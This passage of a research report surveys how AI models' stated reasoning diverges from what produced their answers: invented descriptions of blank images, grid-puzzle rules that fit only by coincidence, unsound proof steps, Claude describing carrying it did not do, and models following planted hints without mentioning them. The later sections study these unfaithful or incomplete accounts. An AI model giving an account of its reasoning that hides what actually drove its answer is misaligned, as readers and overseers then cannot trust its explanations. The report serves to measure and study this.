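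Models can be less likely to answer that an image contains nothing useful when they write out their reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues also added the option "Cannot determine from the image" to the grey-image test, where it was the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4 percent of the time when it answered directly but only 43.4 percent of the time when it wrote a chain of thought. Eight reasoning models that other groups built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it between 5.6 and 47.7 percent of the time.

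One of these models, ViGoRL-Spatial, received a grey image and a question about where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance was at the bottom of the image and the trees were higher up, and gave coordinates to support this. Caves are usually below trees, so the same invented description could have led to the right answer for a real photograph.

It is less clear what happens inside a model when it invents an image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that the model sometimes answers from patterns in the text, and sometimes forms a false internal representation of an image and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from a benchmark's text would prevent only the first process.

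They looked for signs of this by running two open models on medical and academic questions with and without the images. They labelled a response a "mirage" if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it had the image. On questions about radiology images, a classifier given one response at a time was right 72 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One that compared two responses to slightly different wordings of the same question was right 96 to 97 percent of the time.

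The classifiers were clearly detecting something, but, as with the blank-image comparisons, a matching answer does not prove that the model ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two processes as a hypothesis and leave testing the cause of the answers to later work.

### Serious errors and trivial slips

Strict graders may have inflated these error rates by counting slips that don't matter. In one response, GPT-4V described three CT images when there were only two, which is a much less serious error than inventing a tumour. Yeadon and colleagues found that most errors behind right answers to physics questions had no effect on the argument, and the same could be true of image descriptions.

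The doctors in Jin and colleagues' study could grade a rationale as "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". "Partially correct" covered missing details and small inaccuracies that did not significantly change the interpretation of the image. The overall figure of 35.5 percent does not show how serious the flaws were.

Doctors also disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Jin and colleagues had additional doctors grade the 34 questions on general internal medicine and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.70 for the reasoning and 0.56 for medical knowledge, but only 0.47 for the image descriptions, where GPT-4V made most of its mistakes. The 27.2 percent figure for flawed descriptions therefore depends partly on who graded them.

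The true rate of flawed rationales may be higher than the figure. Across the nine specialties, the doctors who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also tended to find more flawed rationales, so less skilled graders may have missed real errors. With only nine doctors, though, the pattern could also reflect differences between the specialties.

Human checks support the judge models' average results more than their verdicts on individual claims. The correlation of 0.69 mentioned earlier, for Uppaal and colleagues' best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, is between the number of false steps the judge counted in each rationale and the number the human annotators counted, so the two could agree on the number but disagree about which steps were false. The correlation was 0.82 on university-level questions but 0.56 on school science questions. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew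 the definition well but were not independent.

Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. Uppaal and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to detect false steps, and its judgments agreed almost perfectly with those of Claude Sonnet 4. But the two models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues compared their automatic checker's labels for individual claims with people's labels. The percentages they report for RealWorldQA fit 132 matches out of 139, or 95 percent. But most of the claims were true, so a checker that approved nearly everything would also have scored well. The checker's separate score for contradicted claims was much lower, at 58.8 out of 100. That score implies that the checker correctly identified five false claims, and that in all seven of its mistakes it either missed a claim that people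 considered false or flagged one that they did not.

The checker's average was much closer to the human one, apparently because its misses and false alarms balanced out. In a larger sample of 200 questions, people judged that the image supported 82.1 percent of the claims they could decide, and the checker's figure was 81.8 percent. An automatic checker can therefore give a fair estimate of how often a model misdescribes images, even if it is unreliable on individual sentences.

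These checks test whether claims are false, but not whether they affect the answer. Uppaal and colleagues examined this effect by having a model rewrite each step that a detector flagged, up to three times, before continuing. For ThinkLite-VL on HallusionBench, this reduced false perception steps from 22.0 to 7.9 percent and raised accuracy from 55.3 to 64.3 percent, so some of the errors must have led to wrong answers. For OpenVLThinker on MMVP, false steps fell from 11.8 to 2.3 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 50.7 to 47.7 percent, so many of its false claims had probably made no difference to the answer.

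A false description can matter to the reader even if it doesn't affect the answer. A doctor can ignore a wrong description of a skin lesion in a multiple-choice quiz if the diagnosis is right, but other doctors reading a medical report may use the description to decide what to examine next or to judge whether the lesion has changed.

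## Grid puzzles: the right output with the wrong rule

A description of a photograph can contain errors that don't affect the answer. In a grid puzzle, the rationale is a rule for producing the answer, so a reader can test it on the examples. Models sometimes give the right output with a rule that fails on the examples. More often, the rule fits the examples but misses the idea behind the puzzle.

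The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) designed simpler puzzles for *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, based on 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each concept has ten sets of examples, and each set has three test grids, which makes 480 puzzles.

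### Three labels for a rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to return an output grid and a rule in words. In the main comparison, the models read the grids as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and could run Python code. The researchers compared the models with people from Moskvichev and colleagues' earlier study, who saw the puzzles as pictures.

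An output was right only if every cell matched the answer key. The researchers read the rules themselves and gave each one of three labels:

- Correct-intended: the rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- Correct-unintended: the rule fits the examples but relies on some other pattern.
- Incorrect: the rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the output is a single cell of the middle colour. One human participant and o3 both gave this rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, put their codes in order and choose the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the examples and gives the right output, but it doesn't use the colour's position in the row.

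Suppose a different row has the codes 2, 5 and 8, in that order. Each appears once, so Claude's rule gives 5, which is also the middle colour. Reordering the row as 5, 2, 8 would expose the problem, because the middle colour is then 2 but Claude's rule still gives 5.

An incorrect rule is ungrounded in this report's terms, because it makes a false claim about the example grids. A correct-unintended rule may have none of the four faults. It is true of the examples and may accurately describe how the model got its output. But it describes a shortcut, so it may fail if a reader applies it to the next puzzle.

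### How often the rule was wrong

The table shows how many outputs were right, and how the researchers labelled the rules behind those right outputs.

| | Right outputs | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
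| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Just over 27 percent of the right outputs from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. Unintended rules account for most of the gap between models and people. The percentages imply that only 23 of o3's 363 right outputs had an incorrect rule, and that 70 of 917, or about 8 percent, did across all three models.

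The human figures are less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules, which were either missing or too unclear to judge. If all of these rules were faulty, people's rate of unintended or incorrect rules would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since a person can understand a puzzle and still describe it badly. Leaving out the unclassified rules gives a rate of 8.9 percent, including 5.0 percent that were incorrect. The difference between this 5.0 percent and o3's 6.3 percent could be due to chance.

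The earlier study did not collect rules from people who gave wrong outputs, but other research suggests what some of those rules might have been. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that reproduced people's wrong outputs on the original ARC puzzles. They found programs for about half of the outputs. Of the reproduced outputs, about 21 percent matched a program that worked on only some of the examples, and 1.7 percent matched one that worked on every example. One program chose the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which worked for the puzzle's first two examples but not the third. Models' wrong outputs showed similar patterns. The programs are reconstructions, so people may have used different rules.

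### How an incorrect rule can give the right output

An incorrect rule may happen to work on the test grid. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, Beger, Fu and colleagues describe a task where the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes. o3's rule was to delete every coloured region that touches the edge of the grid. This rule fails on two of the task's examples, but o3's output was right, presumably because the top and bottom shapes in the test grid were the ones touching the edge.

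Alternatively, the model may write one rule and produce an output that follows another. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing each rule with the model's own output, whether or not the output was right. The two matched in 98.1 percent of cases for o3, 94.5 percent for Gemini and 92.4 percent for Claude. For o3, this leaves about nine mismatches. Even if all nine were among the 23 right outputs with incorrect rules, the other 14 rules must have given the right output on the test grid despite failing on the examples.

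The researchers take this agreement as evidence that the rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. The evidence is fairly weak, because a rule can match a model's output without being the one the model used, and the models gave these rules in the final answer, not in the chain of thought. A better test would be to give Claude the row 5, 2, 8 with the original examples. An answer of 5 would suggest that it was using its stated rule, while 2 would mean it was probably using the position.

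### Rules that fit the examples but miss the concept

Some unintended rules relied on the colour codes, which were supposed to be arbitrary. In a puzzle about "above and below", a few cells of a second colour lay outside the main group, and the solver had to use their position. o3 instead selected the colour with the largest code. This worked because the second colour happened to have the larger code in both examples.

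Other rules used a visible feature that usually accompanies the intended concept. In one puzzle, the input contains colours arranged one inside another, and the output lists them from the outside in. o3 listed them from the most common to the least common. This often gives the same order, because an outer ring tends to cover more cells than the colours inside it. But a ring one cell thick around a solid 5 × 5 square has 24 cells, while the square has 25, so o3's rule would put the square first.

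Claude used a similar rule to find the bottom shape in a stack. For each colour, it calculated the share of the smallest enclosing rectangle that the colour filled, then chose the colour with the lowest share. A partly hidden shape often has a low share, but a thin shape on top can have a lower one. Suppose a thin cross, five cells high and five wide, lies on top of a 9 × 9 square. The cross fills 9 of the 25 cells in its rectangle (36 percent), and the visible part of the square fills 72 of 81 (89 percent), so Claude's rule would choose the cross even though it is on top.

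Models gave unintended rules most often for puzzles about stacked shapes. When models read the grids as numbers, about 30 percent of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended on average, compared with 71 percent for stacked shapes and 45 percent for "horizontal and vertical". These percentages include puzzles where the output was wrong. Few of the rules for stacked shapes mentioned which shape was in front of another.

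Intended and unintended rules are not always easy to tell apart. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. This rule arguably captures the concept, since being connected to the edge is a reasonable definition of "outside", but it would fail on, for example, a solid 3 × 3 magenta square that lay outside. The square's centre cell would touch only other magenta cells, so it would stay magenta.

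Some puzzles also have so few plausible outputs that a model can guess the right one. In one puzzle, the examples suggest that the output should have a cyan line either at the top or on the right. A model that narrows the output to these two options but chooses between them for the wrong reason will be right about half the time.

### Right rules with wrong outputs

When the models received the puzzles as pictures, the pattern reversed. They stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right output:

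| Model, with pictures | Correct-intended rule | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. The researchers found such visual errors in 49 percent of o3's responses, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's. A score based only on outputs therefore underestimates how often the models understood these puzzles. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues' model reportedly described rotations correctly but chose the wrong shape.

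By the paper's percentages, 31 of the three models' 201 right outputs with pictures (15 percent) had an incorrect rule, about twice the rate with numbers. Misreading the examples may be one reason. The two sets of right outputs come from different puzzles, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

### Numbers, pictures and human judgment

One objection to the comparison with people is that they saw pictures while the models read numbers. Nobody looking at a picture would think of sorting the colours by code, but people given the numbers might. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the numerical version shows humanlike reasoning, which the objection does not support.

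With pictures, only 1 of Gemini's 28 right outputs and 2 of Claude's 33 had unintended rules, which suggests that the numbers did encourage such rules. For o3, the rate was 19 percent, almost the same as with numbers. But o3 could use Python to analyse the pictures, which may have turned them back into numbers. Without Python, only 4 of its 59 right outputs from pictures had unintended rules. These groups are small, so this explanation is tentative.

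The researchers also replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&" and tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles. Its score fell from 77.2 to 63.2 percent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 percent in another. They suspect that the model became too used to the standard digits in training. The drop may instead have occurred because grids of punctuation are harder to read. Keeping the digits but changing which colour each one stands for would help separate these explanations.

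The labels depend on judgment. In the main study, one researcher labelled each rule and another reviewed it. To test reliability, four researchers independently labelled the same 192 rules. Pairs of researchers agreed on 84.8 percent of labels on average, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.70. This is good, but 15 percent disagreement is more than enough to change the small counts of incorrect rules. The large difference between models and people in unintended rules is less likely to depend on who did the labelling.

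A model's rule for the same puzzle can also change between attempts. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, and the label stayed the same in all three runs for only 54 to 56 percent of them, although the overall rates were stable. A model that gives an unintended rule may therefore still be able to find the intended one. o3 gave the intended rule for about 57 percent of the puzzles in the main test with numbers, but for 86 percent at least once across four settings.

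### Newer models

All three models date from 2025, and scores on the ARC tests, which count only outputs, have risen sharply since then. o3 scored about 3 percent on the harder puzzles introduced in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, had reached 37.6 percent. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8 percent, with both at 98.5 percent on the original ARC test.

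*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest to repeating the rule study. It tested five newer models, though not the latest ones, on 400 public ARC puzzles and 50 new ones. The models had to write the rule as a program instead of describing it in words, and the researchers ran the program on the original examples and many others. This removes the need for human judgment, but the models wrote the program and produced the output in separate sessions.

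Claude Opus 4.6 got 87.6 percent of outputs right on the public puzzles but only 66.8 percent of programs. So at least 24 percent of its right outputs came without a right program ((87.6 − 66.8) / 87.6). The share would be higher if any right programs belonged to puzzles with wrong outputs.

| Model | Public puzzles: right output | Right program | Minimum share of right outputs without one | New puzzles: right output | Right program | Minimum share of right outputs without one |
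|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 13% | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 11% | 45% | 12% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 24% | 64% | 25% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 22% | 24% | 6% | 75% |

The models did much worse on the new puzzles, which they could not have seen in training. But the shares are not directly comparable with the 27 percent for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program is a stricter test than a sentence, because it has to handle cases that the examples barely show. Some failures were coding errors, and a quarter of MiniMax's programs for the new puzzles did not load. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort.

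Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have correctly written as programs. Their main evidence is that only 21.1 percent of the models' wrong answers to other questions about the public puzzles were consistent with the programs. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer cannot be consistent with a fully correct program. The models' error rate is more informative. After writing a correct program, GPT-5.4 was wrong only 3 percent of the time about whether a pair of grids followed the rule, but it broke the rule 18 percent of the time when it had to make up a new example.

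Testing the same rule on more grids is another way to check whether a right output was a coincidence. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, based on the same 16 concepts. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. Not every failure means that the model had the wrong rule, because a model that knew the rule but had a 10 percent chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time.

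A right result with a wrong theory also occurred in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves, acting on the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough to complete despite this error. The second level required the model to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from its mistake.

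Both of those models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. It kept compact notes on how each game worked, and on the adapted setup it used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. A model with badly wrong theories would struggle to play this well, because later levels tend to expose them. But ARC Prize does not report how often the notes were wrong, so there is still no figure for the newest models to compare with o3's 6.3 percent.

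## Invalid steps, misdescribed arithmetic and unmentioned hints

A reader can test the rule for a grid puzzle by applying it to the examples. A mathematical solution is harder to check because the reader has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. Checking every sentence isn't enough when a model describes a correct method that it did not use, or leaves out a hint that decided its answer, because everything it writes may still be true.

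### Right answers with unsound steps

Olympiad-style inequalities show how far apart answers and reasoning can be. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested models on 200 new problems. Some ask for the largest or smallest constant that keeps an inequality true, and others ask which sign, such as ≥ or <, belongs between two expressions. One of their training problems asks for the largest C such that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

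√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C.

The answer is 3√2/2, or about 2.12. A quick way to find it is to assume that a, b and c are equal. The left side is then smallest when all three are ½, which gives 3√2/2. But this proves only that C can't be larger than 3√2/2, because unequal values might make the left side smaller. The published solution rules this out by showing that the left side is always at least √(x² + (3 − x)²), where x = a + b + c, and that this bound is never below 3√2/2.

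The same shortcut fails on a similar-looking problem. For positive a, b and c, take the sum

√(a/(b + c)) + √(b/(c + a)) + √(c/(a + b)).

Setting a, b and c equal again gives 3√2/2, but the sum approaches 2 when a and b are equal and c shrinks toward 0. A model that tries only equal values would get the first problem right and the second one wrong.

Sheng and colleagues used one judge model to assess the final answer and four to assess the steps. The step judges check for general conclusions drawn from a few test cases, missing or unsupported steps, rounded numbers where the argument needs exact ones, and arithmetic errors. A solution has to pass all five judges to count as fully correct. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

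| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| Average across models | 43.0% | 5.0% | 88% |

The average fell from 47.4 to 4.5 percent even on the problems that ask for a constant, which have no options to guess from, so lucky guesses do not explain the gap.

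The most common fault, a missing or unsupported step, appeared in 85 percent of solutions. It doesn't always make a solution invalid, because a good mathematician could fill some of the gaps. Drawing a general conclusion from test cases is more serious, because the conclusion doesn't follow. Grok 3 mini avoided this fault on only 24 percent of the problems but got 71.5 percent of the answers right, so at least 66 percent of its right answers must have come from solutions with this fault.

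Errors by the judges probably account for little of the gap. The arithmetic judge agreed with human labels on 71 percent of a sample of solutions, and the other step judges agreed on 91 to 96 percent. A solution has to pass all four judges, so if each wrongly failed 5 percent of sound solutions, together they would fail about 19 percent, far less than 88 percent.

A higher limit on solution length increased o3's share of fully correct solutions to about 31 percent, but o1's share stayed at 8 percent.

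These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and later ones write better proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. The models were almost perfect on topics with a standard method but uneven in discrete mathematics. The problem was much smaller in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues checked, which also came from newer models. Only 2 of 154 right answers lacked a valid argument.

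How often right answers come with wrong reasoning probably also depends on the type of question. A model can find the constant in an inequality by trying a few values, but a wrong method seldom gives the right number in a long calculation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites work by Nguyen and colleagues that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between right answers and right reasoning.

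### Proofs that a computer checks

One false claim in the middle of a proof can make the whole argument unsound even if every later step follows from it. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), such an error can be invisible on the surface.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are designed to catch these errors. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or earlier results. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, whereas an answer key checks only the conclusion. A proof assistant would reject the equal-values argument because it covers only the case a = b = c, while the theorem is about all real numbers.

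*ProofGap* (2026) applies this kind of checking to single steps of proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. It turns each step into a small formal problem, consisting of the assumptions available at that point and the goal the step has to establish. In the equal-values argument, the assumptions would be that a, b and c are real numbers, and the goal would be that the left side is at least 3√2/2. This makes it obvious that the argument has not dealt with unequal values.

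Formal checking rules out invalid steps but not false descriptions of a scene. Suppose someone formalizes the earlier question about the person facing the camera but assumes that he faces away. A proof assistant could then verify that the ball is on his right, although the photograph shows it on his left. The program can't check the assumption against the photograph.

A verified proof also doesn't show how a model found the answer. Lean can confirm that 36 + 59 = 95, but the model may have calculated the sum by a different method.

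### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. They built a more readable approximation of the model and identified "features" in it, internal signals that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how the features influenced one another.

When the model received "36+59=", it estimated the size of the sum and worked out its last digit in parallel:

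| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is near 36 and the other is near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 |
| Using a stored result | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither result is enough by itself, but the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

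When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, then carrying the one. Adding 6 and 9 resembles how the model computed the last digit, but the researchers found no carrying. The model got the 9 in 95 by combining its rough estimate of the sum with the last digit.

Another experiment supports this account of the last digit. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

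The trace is incomplete and may omit other processes that contributed to the sum. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. The result also applies only to a sum that the model answered immediately. If the model had first written out the carrying, it could have used those digits to get the answer.

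Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because models learn to do addition in a different way from how they learn to explain it. Training rewards any internal process that gives the right sum, but a model learns to explain sums from texts in which people describe carrying. Spatial explanations could go wrong in the same way, because a model that has read many descriptions of mentally rotating a shape could write one without having done anything similar.

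Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B also adds in an unusual way, using circular representations of numbers. These suit problems like working out that six months after August is February, because the months repeat after twelve.

### Whether models can report their own computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and researchers have since studied more carefully whether models can report what happens inside them. A correct report isn't enough to show that they can. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for a language model, because it was trained to. A newer model might correctly describe the two parallel processes for adding 36 and 59 because its training data described Lindsey and colleagues' work.

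A better test is whether the model's explanation changes when its internal process changes. For the sum, researchers could alter the feature for the last digit and see whether the explanation changes too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides evidence of this kind of link for noticing a disturbance, which is much easier than describing a method of calculation. The researchers disturbed a model's internal state and found that its reports about the disturbance depended on what they had done.

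Models can also learn to report their preferences more accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models reported how much weight they gave to different attributes when making choices. The correlation between reported and actual weights was about 0.5, rising to about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled in the models. However, the experiment covered only stable preferences that affected many choices. It did not test whether a model could explain how it reached a particular answer.

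### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's internal processes is slow and requires access to the model. Planting a hint is a simpler way to study what caused an answer. Researchers ask a question with and without the hint, or with hints toward different answers. If the model's answer follows the hint, they check whether its rationale mentions it. A hint suggests an answer without arguing for it, unlike the planted false reasoning described earlier.

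Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this with 100 questions from CV-Bench about which of two objects is closer to the camera. In one example, the objects are a pillow and a desk, and the right answer is the pillow. The researchers used several kinds of cue:

- **Text:** a sentence giving someone's opinion of the answer, asterisks around one option, or a change in the order of the options.
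- **Image:** a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, or a mirrored picture.

Researchers tested each question with a cue pointing to the right answer and with one pointing to a wrong answer. To measure how often models reported using a cue, they looked only at questions the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. A judge model decided whether the rationale included a statement that the cue had influenced the answer. Rationales that mentioned the cue but dismissed it did not count.

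Models without reinforcement learning for reasoning almost never mentioned the cues they used. Models with such training, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mentioned them much more often, but mentioned image cues less often than text cues. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the positions of the objects. They were also less likely to mention a cue they had used when it pointed to the right answer.

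This last result probably reflects the conflict that a misleading cue creates. In one rationale about the pillow and desk, the model generated an argument that the desk could not be closer, then gave the hint as its reason for choosing the desk. If the hint had pointed to the pillow, there would have been no conflict to explain. Contradictions between reasoning and answers were also more common with misleading cues. Readers are therefore less likely to find an admission or a contradiction when the answer is right.

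Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested influences already in photographs. One set shows land and water birds, sometimes against the wrong background. Qwen2.5-VL-3B identified 93 percent of the birds correctly when the background matched but only 34 percent when it didn't. The share of rationales that mentioned using the background ranged from 41 to 94 percent across twelve models.

In the other set, the models had to say whether a celebrity's hair was blond, which is more often true of the women than the men. Almost none of the rationales gave gender as a reason. But accuracy differed by at most 10 percentage points between photographs that fitted this pattern and those that did not, so gender may have made no difference to most answers, in which case it was correct to leave it out.

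### Hints toward the right answer

When a model follows a misleading hint, it gives a wrong answer, so finding right answers with misleading explanations requires looking at helpful hints separately. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unspoken Hints*, using mathematical and logical problems without answer options. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer. The table shows the results for Gemini 2 Flash.

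| Problems | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a right hint | Mentioned the right hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 68.5% | 94.4% | 0% | 62.9% | 25.7% |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic word problems) | 68.0% | 89.4% | 10.6% | 44.9% | 62.9% |
| MATH-500 (advanced mathematics) | 92.5% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 87.7% | 48.1% |
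| UniADILR (logic) | 41.3% | 77.3% | 35.1% | 34.8% | 46.7% |

The model mentioned right hints less often than wrong ones on every set of problems. The AIME figure for wrong hints is based on only 35 responses, because the other 65 did not follow the required format.

These rates include problems that the model could solve without help, where it had no particular reason to mention the hint. But we can use the scores to calculate a minimum number of right answers that depended on an unmentioned hint. GPT-4o solved 17 AIME problems without a hint. When the prompt contained the right answer, labelled as restricted data, it gave 68 right answers and mentioned the hint in only 3 responses. At least 51 of the right answers were therefore to problems it had not solved without it, and at least 48 of those, or about 71 percent of all 68, did not mention the hint.

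The prompt's wording may have discouraged the model from mentioning the hint. The restricted-data hint included a note telling a research assistant to remove it before using the prompt, so the model may have treated the hint as something it was not meant to see. The required format allowed only reasoning steps and an answer, which may also have discouraged comments about the hint.

Models mentioned hints more often when using them took some work. When the professor's answer was a short calculation instead of a number, Gemini 2 Flash mentioned it in 78 percent of its AIME responses. Its accuracy was only 75.3 percent, so it gained much less from this hint than from a number.

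Hints in images can be just as powerful. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in pictures, with and without added marks that suggested one of the answers. The model got 50 of 100 questions right without marks, 91 with helpful marks and 4 with misleading ones. So at least 41 of the 91 right answers were to questions it had got wrong without marks.

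The researchers measured how often the model mentioned misleading marks, using the 50 questions it could answer without them. It followed the marks in 44 cases and didn't mention them in 40. When a misleading sentence supported the same wrong answer, the model followed the hints in 49 cases and mentioned neither hint in only 6, but 35 of the 49 rationales mentioned the sentence and left out the marks.

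On 40 of the polygon questions, Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked the model to describe the visual evidence and mention any cues. It then mentioned a cue every time it followed one, but still gave the hinted wrong answer to 39 questions, the same number as without this request.

Some newer models also follow hints without mentioning them. The researchers tested small models from three leading companies with misleading cues in both the text and the image, using polygon questions that each model could answer without them:

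| Model | Followed the cues | Followed them without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 | 6 |

On questions comparing the style or appearance of images, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them.

A model's visible answer may also reveal less than its preliminary reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4 percent of them, a mention of the hint appeared in the preliminary reasoning but not in the visible answer.

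All these rates depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate of acknowledging hints was 69.7 percent under one method of classifying responses and 82.6 percent under another.

### When an omitted hint matters

An omitted hint does not necessarily make a rationale false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short explanation cannot describe everything that happened inside a model. Suppose a hint favours the pillow, but the model's answer also depends on the fact that the pillow partly hides the desk. The explanation "The pillow hides part of the desk, so it is closer" then gives a true and actual reason for the answer, even though it omits the hint.

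To test this argument, they gave text-only questions to three small models. They first took the rationales that failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer, and replaced them with three dots. In many of the tests, this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so those rationales had affected the answers even though they left out the hint. A further analysis found that hints worked partly by changing the rationale, which in turn changed the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers a similar possibility, in which a hint slightly biases many steps of the reasoning without appearing in any of them.

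A rationale can also affect the answer simply by stating it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with 50 questions about the colours of objects in photographs, again with misleading cues. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B different pieces of text before it answered:

| Text supplied | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The rationale it had written with the misleading cues | 3 |
| The rationale it had written without the cues | 30 |
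| Only the answer it had given without the cues | 38 |
| The rationale written without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

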